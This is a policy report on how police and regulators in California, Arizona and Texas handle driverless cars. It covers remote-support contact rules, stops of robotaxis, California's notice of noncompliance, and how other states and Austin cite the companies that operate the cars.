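Some operators still send staff along with their cars. Motional's plan for Nevada (2026) names staff in the front seat, or in a car following directly behind, as the first contact. But a driverless truck may be many miles from any of its developer's staff. Kodiak runs a 24-hour command centre for its trucks and keeps a printed copy of its full plan in a box on the cab. When an officer has finished with the truck, they tell the command centre, which then gives instructions for releasing it.

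### The 30-second rules

All of these plans depend on somebody answering the phone. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved. One call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to California State Assembly staff. Waymo's hotline was already open 24 hours a day, so a published number was evidently not enough.

Since 1 July 2026 California has set a time limit. For driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds, California DMV requires the manufacturer to certify that:

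- it runs a dedicated emergency telephone line whenever its cars are on public roads, with enough staff to pick up within 30 seconds;
- each car has a two-way voice device through which police or other emergency officials nearby can reach remote staff within 30 seconds of asking;
- whoever answers on either channel has "situational awareness" of the car, which in practice must mean at least knowing where it is and what it is doing;
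- remote staff can immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

Driverless test cars must meet the same requirements. Heavier trucks must have the telephone line, with the same 30-second limit, but the voice device rule does not apply to them.

A dispatcher can phone about a car that no officer has reached yet, while an officer beside the car can use the voice device without looking up a number or reading out a licence plate. An officer who would rather not lean into the cabin can phone instead.

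The 30-second limit covers only the time until a person answers. It does not cover how long that person then takes to unlock a door or move the car, which may matter more to an officer standing in a live traffic lane. The rules also count customer support and dispatching as "remote operations support", so their wording seems to let a manufacturer meet the limit by having a support agent answer and pass the request to a colleague who can control the car. The officer would still be waiting, and the department could not see the delay in a call log that showed only pick-up times.

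The voice device requirement may also face a legal challenge. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that California may be encroaching on vehicle design, which NHTSA regulates, by requiring the device and a cabin light that shows when the system is driving. Federal rules could then override the state's. The telephone line requirement looks less open to challenge because it concerns how a company staffs its operations and requires no equipment in the car.

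### Who the remote staff are

California DMV regulations require remote drivers and remote assistants to obey an officer's commands during a traffic stop or inspection. They must not cause the vehicle to move unless an officer tells them to.

The standards for the two jobs otherwise differ widely. A remote driver needs a permit from the department and must have held a valid licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point. Anyone who has caused a crash that hurt or killed someone is disqualified, as is anyone convicted of drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. The manufacturer must also tell the department how it will keep fatigue from affecting remote drivers. Remote drivers of heavy trucks are also subject to federal working-hour limits and drug-testing rules.

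A remote assistant needs only a valid licence, with no minimum period and no check of past driving. The manufacturer must train and certify assistants for each type of request they handle, and keep a list of who has qualified for what. The light licence requirement makes some sense, since an assistant does not steer or brake. But an assistant may well be the person who decides, from camera images, whether a stopped car may creep forward past an officer, and that decision takes much of the same judgement as driving.

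The record checks are harder to apply to remote drivers who work abroad on a foreign licence, which California allows. A manufacturer must enrol these drivers in the state's Employer Pull Notice Program, which alerts employers to changes in a worker's driving record, but a conviction in another country would probably never appear in the state's records.

A competent remote assistant can immobilise a car as quickly from abroad as from the next county, so the assistant's location may matter little to an officer's immediate needs. It matters more when the assistant refuses an order. An officer can arrest a driver at the roadside for refusing, but if the worker is overseas, the practical sanction falls on the manufacturer, which must keep anyone who doesn't meet the requirements out of the job and can lose its permit.

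### San Francisco, April 2022

The rule against moving a car during a stop addresses what happened in an early, widely watched encounter. At about 10 p.m. on 1 April 2022, San Francisco police stopped a Cruise car on Clement Street because its headlights were off. FOX6's *Driverless car pulled over by San Francisco police* describes a video in which an officer walked to the driver's window and found nobody at the wheel. He tried the door, but it was locked. As he walked back to his patrol car, the Cruise car drove across the junction and pulled over again on the far side, with the police behind it.

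According to Cruise's account, published by The Robot Report (2022), the car first yielded to the police vehicle by stopping in its lane. When Cruise's staff realised that the car was the subject of the stop, and saw that the officer was clear of it, they directed it to the nearest safe place to pull over, which many viewers took for an attempt to escape. The car had been driving without headlights because of human error.

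Cruise staff moved the car because it was standing in a traffic lane, as a careful driver might have done. They apparently did not tell the officer first, which a driver could have done by calling out of the window. Silicon UK's *Cruise Denies Its Autonomous Car Sought To Evade Police* (2022) reports that the officer was seen phoning Cruise only after the second stop. GDN Online reports that the company had given San Francisco police a dedicated number for such situations, that officers reached the right staff and that they issued no citation. Under the current rules, Cruise's staff would have had to wait for the officer to direct the move.

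### Phoenix, June 2024

Shortly after 11 a.m. on 19 June 2024, a Phoenix officer saw a Waymo car driving in the oncoming lanes beside roadworks and turned on his lights. "It takes off in the intersection," he later told a passer-by, in body-camera footage that Futurism quotes. According to the police dispatch record, the car ran a red light and "FREAKED OUT" before it pulled over.

According to Police1's summary of Waymo's account, inconsistent construction signs led the car into the wrong lane, and it was then blocked from returning for about 30 seconds. When the officer began the stop, the car moved forward to clear the junction and turned into the next car park. Waymo said the whole incident lasted about a minute.

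Both accounts can be true. Driving instructors teach people to clear a junction before stopping, and from behind this can look like fleeing. A human driver would probably have indicated, slowed down or raised a hand to show that she had noticed the patrol car. California's ban on moving during a stop might not have helped, because it applies to remote staff and, by Waymo's account, the car was still pulling over.

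The officer walked to the driver's window and said "Hi", and an automated voice replied "Connecting to rider support", according to The Independent's *Nobody's home*. He told the representative that the car had driven into oncoming traffic. The encounter ended there, and the dispatch record closes with "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER". That entry may reflect police practice more than the law, since officers in Arizona can cite a driverless vehicle.

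### San Bruno, September 2025

Just after midnight on Saturday 27 September 2025, two officers in San Bruno, a suburb south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo car made a U-turn in front of them from a left-turn-only lane, beside a sign forbidding U-turns. The officers pulled in behind the car with their lights on, and it stopped. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol's partner looked inside and said, "Oh, no one's in it." Levenson and Rosenhall reconstruct the stop in The New York Times from an interview with Smithmatungol.

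Waymo had trained these officers, and they knew to use the car's two-way voice system. A representative answered and thanked them for reporting the illegal turn. The officers then drove away, leaving the car where it was. The police department wrote on social media that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", and the post drew more than 500 comments, many from people angry that Waymo had not been ticketed. Smithmatungol said in *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* (Har, 2025) that police could leave a parking ticket with a vehicle but needed a human driver or operator to cite a moving violation.

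By the usual measures, the San Bruno stop went better than the other two. The car stopped promptly, stayed put and connected the officers to a representative, who could only take a report. An officer who asks a driver "Why did you turn there?" usually gets an answer, and can judge even from a poor one whether the driver is drunk, lost or careless. The cause of a driverless car's mistake may be in its software, and engineers can take days to find it. Waymo later said it had taken "immediate steps to address this", but the two officers had no way to check.

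None of the three encounters ended in a citation. They became public because someone filmed them or a police department posted about them, so they are probably odder than the average stop, but they suggest that reaching the company had become easier by 2025.

### What police still lack

In 2020 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police leaders, published *Autonomous Road Vehicles and Law Enforcement*, a study of what police would most need in order to deal with autonomous vehicles over the next five years. In 2025, at the end of that period, Smithmatungol told Levenson and Rosenhall that enforcement "feels like it's still in the beta-testing stage". He complained that officers lacked clear rules on what they could do after the car had stopped. Since July 2026, California officers have at least been able to send the manufacturer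 a notice of noncompliance.

Contact has improved most since 2020, at least on paper. California now guarantees officers a person on the line, who may not move the car without permission. Training has also spread. Waymo reported that more than 15,000 first responders at over 75 agencies had been trained by the end of 2024, and it now reports more than 35,000 at over 150. Police1 reports that the company usually trains local crews before it opens a service to the public. With the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), Waymo has added a free, self-paced online course for officers. GHSA also intends the course for tow-truck operators, who may be the last to handle a car after a stop.

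These numbers measure attendance, but San Bruno is a small piece of evidence that training works, since the officers remembered what to do when they faced a situation at midnight that neither had met before. An officer without the training may be much less prepared. Culver City Police Department's *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024), a bulletin issued when the cars arrived in that city, refers officers to Waymo's guidebook "located in the watch commanders office". The guidebook is of little use to an officer standing beside the car unless a colleague reads it out over the radio.

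Officers also have no control of their own for shutting the car off. Emergency workers being trained by Zoox asked whether they could do this manually. The answer was "not yet", though the company was working on it, according to Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*, which summarises a Washington Post report. California's rules govern how an override system must work if a car has one, but do not require one. A fair argument for leaving it out is that a thief or a prankster may learn to use any switch that officers can. But without one, if the phone network is down or the support centre is swamped with calls, an officer can only open a door and chock the wheels.

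A common procedure, with one light that always means "this car will not move" and one place for the documents, would probably help officers more than another device. The state tells each manufacturer which topics its plan must cover, but lets it choose the signals and the places. An officer who has learned to look behind a Waymo's sun visor for the papers will have to look elsewhere on a Zoox, which has no sun visor. One who has learned from Zoox that unlit indicators mean the system is off could walk up to a Tesla that is showing no lights but is still in autonomous mode. The Texas state police alone list plans from 16 companies, and few patrol officers will memorise them all.

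## California's notice of noncompliance

The San Bruno officers who stopped an empty Waymo car in September 2025 had nobody to ticket because California wrote its rules on moving violations for human drivers. An officer who stops someone for speeding or running a red light writes a notice to appear in court with the driver's name and licence number, and the driver signs a promise to answer the charge. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said in a 2026 Los Angeles Times story, *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, that "existing citations must be issued to a licensed person". Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* points out that this rule puts the penalty on the person who committed the offence and spares an owner who wasn't driving.

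The registered owner of a vehicle is liable for its parking tickets, so a parking officer doesn't need to know who parked it. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) uses figures from San Francisco's transportation agency. Waymo's cars received 4,178 tickets in the city in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, a total of 8,309. Fines for the two years came to $957,008 by 17 July, or about $115 a ticket. In 2024, the company received 589 tickets and $65,065 in fines.

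Part of the rise reflects a larger fleet. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area in August 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. But the tickets seem to have increased faster than the cars, from about 80 a week in 2025 to about 145 a week in 2026. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that roughly a quarter of the tickets were for stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses, and that 577 came from a single stretch of North Point Street near Pier 39. The Washington Times (2025) reported that, according to Waymo, most of its parking violations happen when a car drops off a rider and the only alternatives are a busy road or a place far from the destination.

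The city could therefore fine Waymo thousands of times for stopping in the wrong place, but police officers could not fine it for running a red light. The notice of noncompliance lets officers record a moving violation against the company, although it carries no fine.

### What the officer does

The notice comes from a law that Phil Ting, then a member of the State Assembly from San Francisco, introduced in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) added section 38752 to the Vehicle Code, but the new section could not take effect until the DMV had written detailed rules. For cars in commercial service those rules are in section 228.42 of the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, and a parallel section covers test cars. Officers have been able to issue notices since 1 July 2026. (The California State Assembly staff's paper gives 1 January,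 but the regulation sets the July date.)

Any peace officer, including city police, sheriff's deputies and Highway Patrol officers, can issue a notice of noncompliance for an alleged violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance adopted under it. The officer must have observed the alleged violation, so a resident who films a robotaxi making an illegal turn can send the video to the police or the DMV but cannot start the process alone.

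The officer fills in a form, OL 325, which must record at least:

- confirmation that the autonomous technology was engaged;
- the alleged violation;
- the date;
- the time;
- the location;
- the car's licence plate number.

The regulation does not require a driver's name, a signature or a court date. Of the items it does require, officers may have the most trouble establishing that the autonomous technology was engaged, because they cannot see software at work. An empty driver's seat is strong evidence, and during a stop the officer can ask the remote staff or check the signals described in the manufacturer's first responder interaction plan. It is harder to tell when somebody is in the seat. Section 38752 applies to any autonomous vehicle whose technology is engaged, including a level 3 car with its owner behind the wheel, and from the next lane that car looks the same whether the owner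 or the system is driving.

The next steps depend on whether the officer stops the car. During a stop, the officer must give a name and department and follow section 2806.5 of the Vehicle Code, which requires police to state the reason for a stop before asking questions. With no driver present, the officer would naturally speak to the person on the voice link. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers, suggests that the officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves the form with the car's registration and insurance papers, which are behind a sun visor in a Waymo Jaguar. If the company has sent someone to the scene, the officer can give them the form instead.

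An officer can also issue a notice without stopping the car, which is useful when the officer is on foot, is busy with something else or would have to chase a robotaxi through traffic. The officer must then send copies to the DMV and to the manufacturer, at the address in its interaction plan, within 72 hours of the incident.

The manufacturer has 72 hours from receiving a notice to submit it to the DMV electronically. The officer can shorten this to 24 hours by marking the form for priority review, if the car's driving gave the officer reason to believe that it presented "a clear or potential danger or risk of injury to others". Most red-light violations at a busy junction would probably meet this low threshold.

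Both deadlines start when the company receives the notice, but section 228.42 does not define when that happens if an officer leaves the notice behind a sun visor. The statute had counted the 72 hours from when the officer issued the notice, while letting the DMV choose another period. If the officer told the remote operator about the notice, the company would struggle to claim it didn't know. Otherwise, the car may carry passengers for the rest of the night before a depot worker finds the form. Something similar already happens with parking tickets. On 10 November 2026 a Waymo drove through San Francisco with a ticket stuck to its windscreen, as Maxwell reported, presumably because nobody was there to take it off.

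Section 228.42 then allows the DMV to demand technical data about the car's sensors, the car's speed and acceleration, the software's braking and steering commands, and camera footage marked to show which objects the system was tracking. The DMV can also ask for audio and video of the stop, from its beginning until the company received the notice. A traffic court judging a human driver usually has little evidence beyond the officer's and the driver's accounts.

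California requires every autonomous vehicle to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. Section 228.42 sets no such requirement for violations that do not involve a collision. A company that keeps its recordings only briefly might therefore have little left to give the DMV when it asks, although a priority notice makes that less likely.

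### What the DMV can do with a notice

Under section 38752, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute what the officer saw. The notice's effect depends on which of several measures, if any, the DMV decides to take.

| Measure | When the DMV can use it | What it means for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary information notice | After a notice of noncompliance, a credible report from the public or another sign of trouble | It must explain the incident and identify others of the same type |
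| Request for information | After an incident that involved a violation or driving outside the permit's terms | It must supply a full description, with records |
| Restriction | When the problem does not call for a full suspension | Fewer cars, a smaller area, shorter hours, no driving on some roads or in some weather, or a person on board |
| Refusal of an application | After a breach of the autonomous vehicle rules, or if the cars pose an unreasonable risk | It cannot add new areas, types of road or vehicle models |
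| Suspension or revocation | After a breach of the rules, misleading information or an unreasonable risk, among other grounds | It must stop operating the affected cars |

The requests for information may turn out to be the most useful of these for ordinary violations. A company need only answer in good faith within a reasonable time, but the DMV can set a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. Running a red light is listed in the regulation as an example of driving that may justify a shorter deadline. The DMV can demand the software's version number, the factors that led to the incident and the steps taken to prevent another. It can also ask for every incident of the same kind, so a single officer's observation can oblige a company to search the records of its whole fleet.

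The DMV can suspend the permit of a company that ignores such a request. A company that withholds a notice also risks suspension, because the California DMV memo warns that late filing may lead to the permit being restricted, suspended or revoked.

The DMV must give 30 days' written notice of most suspensions and revocations, and a company that requests a hearing within ten days gets one before the order takes effect. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. At a hearing on an immediate suspension, the company must show why the suspension should not continue. To have a restriction lifted, a company must submit data on how it has dealt with the deficiency.

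No number of notices triggers any of these measures automatically. Groveman told the Los Angeles Times that the DMV would review each incident, investigate where necessary and decide what correction was needed, if any. It could restrict or suspend a manufacturer that could not correct the problem or kept breaking the rules. The decision is therefore left almost entirely to the department, which was cautious about acting before 2026. According to California State Assembly staff, it had acted against only Cruise and Pony.ai since it began authorising autonomous vehicles. Pony.ai's test car had hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021.

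The DMV's caution was easier to understand when it could only suspend or revoke a permit, since shutting a whole service is an extreme response to an illegal U-turn. An early version of Ting's bill would have written smaller steps into the statute, according to *AB 1777*, the California Assembly Transportation Committee's analysis of the bill. The final act left them out, but the DMV added them to its regulations in 2026, and it showed that it was willing to use them that November by imposing a freeway restriction on Waymo.

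### The same red light with and without a driver

Suppose an officer in San Francisco sees a car enter an intersection two seconds after the light turns red. Nobody is hurt, but a cyclist has to brake.

If a human driver runs a red light, the officer stops the car, checks the driver's licence and writes a citation under section 21453 of the Vehicle Code. The base fine is $100, but state and county surcharges raise it to around $500. A conviction also puts one point on the driver's record. Drivers can usually keep the point hidden from insurers by attending traffic school. A driver who gets four points within 12 months risks losing the licence. A driver who thinks the light was still yellow can contest the citation in traffic court.

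If the car is a robotaxi, the officer may stop it and speak to the remote staff, or let it go and send the notice later. The alleged violation is the same, and the officer marks the form for priority review because of the cyclist.

| | Human driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for it | The driver | The manufacturer |
| Document | Notice to appear in court | Notice of noncompliance |
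| Fine | About $500 with surcharges | None |
| Record | One point on the driver's licence | A report to the DMV within 24 hours |
| Repeated violations | Four points in 12 months can cost the licence | The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit, with no fixed threshold |
| Who decides a dispute | A traffic court | The DMV, with a hearing if it acts against the permit |
| Likely correction | This driver may take more care | New software may change every car in the fleet |

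A human driver who gets a ticket faces a small but fairly certain penalty. The company may face no penalty, or an order that takes hundreds of cars off the road. If the DMV asks for the data and learns that the software misjudged the length of the yellow light, the company might correct the error in every car within a few weeks, which no ticket to a human could achieve. But if the DMV files the notice and does nothing more, the company will only have had to submit a form.

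The company's right to dispute the notice is also of limited use. Neither section 38752 nor section 228.42 sets up a procedure for deciding whether the car ran the light. The hearings described above concern orders against a permit, so a company that objects to a single notice can only try to persuade DMV staff. Officers who believe a company's explanation is wrong have no hearing where they can challenge it either.

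### Why the notice carries no fine

Ting originally planned to let police ticket the manufacturer. He told Streetsblog California (2024) that he wanted to "make sure that autonomous vehicles are treated like us" by law enforcement. The bill still contained that plan in the summer of 2024, when the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, opposed it.

The council's director of governmental affairs set out its objections in letters collected with *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024* (Jasperson, 2024). Traffic courts deal with individuals. If a person fails to appear or pay, the court can add further fines, and the case may end in a suspended driving licence or in collection from wages, tax refunds or bank accounts. The council argued that these measures did not clearly apply to manufacturers. It worried that a court might penalise a company for ignoring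 a citation it had never received, and that unpaid fines and repeat cases would pile up. It also thought a court was a slow way to tell a manufacturer that its car was malfunctioning, and preferred an administrative process run by the DMV.

Ting amended the bill on 23 August, replacing the ticket with the notice, and the council withdrew its opposition five days later. He then defended the change in an interview with Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He said that tickets would have become a cost of doing business for companies worth billions, and that points meant nothing to a company with no driving licence to lose. "I am not doing this so I can fine the companies," he said. He wanted the DMV to learn what was going wrong on the streets.

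The council's objections to traffic court are persuasive, but they mostly don't apply to fines themselves. A company has no wages to garnish, but California could have let the DMV impose a civil penalty through the administrative process that the council suggested. Waymo already pays its San Francisco parking tickets without going before a judge, through a city programme for fleets. The concern that citations would go astray is also weak for robotaxi operators, which hold DMV permits and must publish a contact address for first responders. The council conceded that the DMV would probably have accurate details for fully autonomous companies. It was more concerned about cars with autonomous features, whose makers might be harder to reach.

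Ting's argument about the cost of doing business has better evidence, from parking tickets. San Francisco's fines averaged about $51,000 a month from January 2025 to July 2026. California State Assembly staff put Waymo's trips in the state at more than a million a month in September 2025, so the fines came to roughly five cents a trip. Fines that small give a company little reason to change its drop-off points, and the 577 tickets from one stretch of North Point Street suggest that Waymo was slow to do so. A $500 fine for running a red light would cost more per offence, but it would still be a minor expense unless officers caught such violations very often.

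That is an argument against small fines, but a penalty that rose with each repeat of the same fault, or with the size of the fleet, could be large enough to matter. California has considered fining these companies for other failures. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyses a bill that would impose civil penalties for breaching duties on remote staff, emergency response and manual overrides. According to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the Senate had passed the bill by 27 votes to 9 before an Assembly committee considered it on 1 July 2026. Police could first issue notices of noncompliance on the same day.

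### Unequal treatment and self-delivered notices

Critics immediately attacked the amended bill, mainly as unfair. Peter Finn of the Teamsters, a union that represents commercial drivers, told Mission Local that ordinary Californians would love to get "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket". The union has an interest in slowing driverless vehicles down, but Finn's comparison is accurate. A delivery driver who makes an illegal U-turn pays the fine himself, and one who keeps doing it may lose his licence and his job. Aaron Peskin, then president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and a persistent critic of the industry, agreed that the law would treat machines better than people. But he called it a step in the right direction because the state would start to receive information that companies had been keeping to themselves.

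The equal-treatment argument is strongest if the purpose of a ticket is to punish, because two road users who create the same danger should then get the same penalty. It is weaker if the purpose is to prevent the next violation. A fine works on a human driver because she remembers it when she next approaches a yellow light. A robotaxi's driving changes only when the company's engineers change it, and a permit restriction is more likely than a $500 bill to make them do so. Even so, the public may reasonably want to see some penalty for breaking the law, and it can't see an inquiry inside the DMV.

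A second criticism concerns how notices reach the DMV. After a traffic stop, the notice goes to the company, which has to forward the allegation against itself, although Ting described a notice that "goes directly to the DMV". California State Assembly staff observed that police need not send the department a copy and that it was unclear how police could check whether it had received one. The first point is correct only for traffic stops, because section 228.42 requires officers to send the DMV a copy when they issue a notice without a stop. As a result, the DMV may hear only from the company about a robotaxi that an officer pulled over and inspected, even though it hears directly from an officer who watched one from across the street.

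A company would take a serious risk by hiding a notice. The officer knows the notice exists, a passenger with a phone may know too, and the DMV can suspend a permit over a missing report. Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had withheld part of a video. An accidental failure seems more likely, such as a form slipping under a seat. Requiring officers to email the DMV a copy of every notice would remove both risks, and nothing in the rules stops a police department from doing so voluntarily.

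Before the bill became law, the legislature's own analysis, quoted by Jalopnik, noted that it did not establish what would happen to a manufacturer that received a notice or failed to pass one on. Land Line, a magazine for truckers, reported at the time that the DMV would work out the details, including possible penalties, before the law took effect. The regulations allow sanctions for failing to report and list a notice among the grounds for demanding information, but they specify no consequence for the violation itself. In June 2026, Assembly staff still found it unclear what the DMV would do with a notice.

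Defenders of the system reply that the notices are most valuable in aggregate. According to Assemblymember Phil Ting's office (2024), with enough notices the DMV can track how safely each company's cars behave and adjust permits to match. Manufacturers now also report their mileage every quarter, so the department could calculate each company's notices per million miles and check whether the rate falls after a software update. But officers see only a fraction of violations, and a company whose cars work in a district with many traffic patrols would collect more notices than one whose cars drive equally badly elsewhere. A sudden cluster of notices for the same manoeuvre would be more informative than a comparison between companies.

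The other reply is that one notice can correct a whole fleet. That is true in principle, but only if the correction works. Waymo's June 2026 update for freeway construction zones reached every affected car, yet its cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. The threat to the permit makes the reply credible because it gives the company a reason to keep working on a fault after the first fix fails.

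### Notices since July 2026

There appears to be no public count of the notices officers have issued since their new powers took effect on 1 July 2026, and no public account of how the DMV responded to any of them. Maxwell described the powers in November but gave no number. Section 228.42 requires companies to report notices to the DMV but does not require the DMV to publish them.

In November, the DMV imposed the one major sanction of the period, restricting Waymo's freeway driving. It is unclear whether notices of noncompliance contributed to this. The department cited the incidents themselves when explaining the decision to KQED. Highway Patrol officers saw one of these, at the Interstate 280 traffic break, from close range and could have sent a notice without pulling the car over, but it is unknown whether they did. The department can open an inquiry based on a news report or an online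 video, so it could have reached the same decision without receiving any notices on form OL 325.

The DMV should have the figures, since every notice is supposed to reach it within days. San Francisco's parking data became public only after a local news site obtained them from the city. A similar request to the DMV could show whether officers are using the new form and whether the notices lead to any action.

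## Who answers for a traffic offence in other jurisdictions

California sends its notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, with no fine. Other jurisdictions have mostly either kept the ordinary traffic ticket but named a new recipient, or left penalties to the body that licenses the cars. Useful points of comparison are who receives the penalty, what it is, whom the police must be able to reach and what an officer may order the car to do.

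### Arizona and Texas

The Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* treats an engaged automated driving system as the "driver or operator" when police or courts assess whether the car obeyed traffic law. Software cannot pay a fine, so before a car runs without a human driver, a person or company must file a written statement with the state's transport department. The filer acknowledges that it "may be issued a traffic citation or other applicable penalty" if the car breaks the law. The filer need not own the car, so if a haulier buys a truck and the software developer files the statement, the developer gets the ticket.

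Arizona law also treats the engaged system as performing electronically "all physical acts required by a driver". This deals with rules that assume a driver has hands and feet, but it does not explain how an officer should deliver a citation to a company. A neighbouring section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Arizona Statutes* (2026), partly addresses this by requiring the state police to maintain a protocol for driverless cars that covers how companies provide contact information "for insurance and citation purposes". The Phoenix officer whose 2024 stop ended with a dispatch note about being unable to cite a computer therefore had a legal recipient for the ticket, but he probably lacked a routine for sending it.

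Arizona's transport department has its own, slower procedure. According to Justia's *2025 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2025), the department can give notice that it intends to suspend a car's registration or restrict its operation if the car is not in "safe mechanical condition" and endangers people. Although that phrase suits worn brakes better than software that misidentifies traffic cones, the legislators evidently had software in mind as well, because the company may answer the notice by describing adjustments to its automated driving system.

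Texas traffic law used to treat the owner of the driving system as the car's operator. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, makes the system itself "the operator of the vehicle" when it is engaged. If the car runs under a state authorisation, the authorisation holder "shall be issued any citation"; otherwise, the car's owner receives it. The rule determines who receives a citation, but officers can still give a warning instead, as Jalopnik notes.

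Anyone who carries goods or passengers commercially without a human driver needs this authorisation, but private owners who use a driverless car for personal trips do not. An applicant must state that its cars can obey traffic law, carry a recording device, are insured and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. It must also have given the state police a first responder interaction plan explaining how to contact a "fleet support specialist", who must be available whenever the car is operating. The Act sets no time limit for the specialist to answer, whereas California allows 30 seconds. Operating without authorisation is a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

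The Act took effect on 1 September 2025, but the state could not enforce the authorisation requirement until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the final rules came into force. On that day Waymo had 577 vehicles on the state register and Tesla had 42, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). An officer can look up a car's status on a state website.

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) defines the operator as the person or entity that causes the driving system to engage, whereas the Act defines it as the system itself. This makes no practical difference for a Waymo, since one company owns the car, starts it and holds the authorisation. It could confuse an officer who stops a truck that a haulier sends out under a developer's authorisation, because the haulier is the operator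 according to the information sheet, but the citation goes to the developer under the Act.

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) can suspend, revoke or restrict an authorisation because of how a car drives only if the driving has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, which means death, serious permanent disfigurement, or long-lasting loss or impairment of a bodily function. TxDMV writes that it is unlikely to act in lesser cases. A car speeding past construction workers might meet the standard, but an illegal U-turn on an empty street is a matter for the police alone. Members of the public can also report serious concerns through a complaint process announced in TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

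Even in a serious case, the department must first send the company its evidence and allow a reasonable time for a correction. If the company fails to certify that it has fixed the problem, the department issues a decision, which the company has ten days to challenge. The order takes effect only after that review. The company can then ask for a hearing, and if the hearing does not take place within the statutory 60 days, the state automatically restores the authorisation. But the department can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork, so Texas can stop a fleet faster for an out-of-date form than for dangerous driving. California's regulator did not have to allow time for a correction before it took Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026.

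The Act also does not connect the police with the regulator. A company that receives a hundred ordinary citations must answer each one in court, but the regulator cannot suspend its authorisation on the basis of the number alone.

### Austin's citations

According to *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, a presentation to a city transport commission (Bray, 2025), Austin could cite companies for moving violations by their driverless cars. Police could not issue a ticket and instead had to file a complaint with the municipal court.

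An empty car is difficult to ticket because nobody is there to sign a promise to pay or appear in court. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police worked out a substitute with the court, according to *Austin's challenge in ticketing driverless cars*, from the local television station KXAN's programme Inside the Investigation. The officer describes the violation in a sworn affidavit, a supervisor approves it and the police send it to the court. White told city council members in April 2026 that an ordinary ticket takes only a few minutes, according to Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026).

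Stacy McKenzie, an administrative specialist at the court, told Axios that staff have to work out which corporate representative to summon and deal with companies that appear through lawyers. They also have few ways to make a company comply with an order. California's Judicial Council had raised much the same objection to ticketing manufacturers.

As a result, Austin police have issued very few of these citations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council presented with update on driverless cars* put the total at three in the summer of 2025. KXAN later found nine over three years. White had thought there were six, the same number a police spokesperson gave Axios in June 2026. Meanwhile, the city had logged hundreds of incidents and complaints, many from its own police.

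The gap between nine and several hundred overstates how much the paperwork discourages officers. The log includes residents' complaints about incidents no officer witnessed, and cars that froze in the road, which may not be a traffic offence. White also told KXAN that officers dealing with a stuck car mostly want it out of the way. Still, an officer who has spent half an hour getting a robotaxi moved has little reason to spend more time on an affidavit.

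Senate Bill 2807 did not solve this. It names the recipient of a citation, but Axios reports that the rules adopted under it do not address citations. The state police told KXAN that they would ticket driverless cars with or without a signature. If courts accept those tickets, Austin could probably drop its affidavits. The city has little room to devise its own solution, because the Act bars local governments from imposing any "regulation related to the operation of an automated motor vehicle". That ban might well cover an ordinance requiring each company to name an agent for court papers.

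Parking tickets are easier to issue, but the published totals differ. Axios obtained city figures showing 21 parking citations from November 2024 to the end of May 2026, 20 to Waymo and one to Zoox. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*, citing city records obtained by The Wall Street Journal, reports 83 citations to Waymo, totalling $9,325. The Journal's records cover a slightly longer period, but that cannot account for a fourfold difference. The two requests may have returned different sets of records, since the municipal court handles some parking violations, such as stopping in a space for disabled drivers.

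The larger total of 83 is also doubtful, because Carscoops lists 64 tickets for tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking, which already add up to 86. Dnistran, in *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem*, says the 83 citations are the ones Waymo had paid, for $7,433, with another $1,892 outstanding. If so, the full number is higher. The largest fine was $519, for stopping in a disabled space. Two cases were dismissed through a plea bargain, so Waymo does contest some tickets.

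The most productive enforcement in Austin came from cameras on the school district's buses, which record cars passing while the stop arm is out. A contractor filters the video, the district's police decide whether there was a violation, and the registered owner receives a citation by post. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported 24 Waymo violations in the school year, about one in 300 of the more than 7,000 for all vehicles. But Waymo had at most a few hundred cars in the city, so its rate per car was probably well above average, even allowing for the long hours robotaxis spend on the road.

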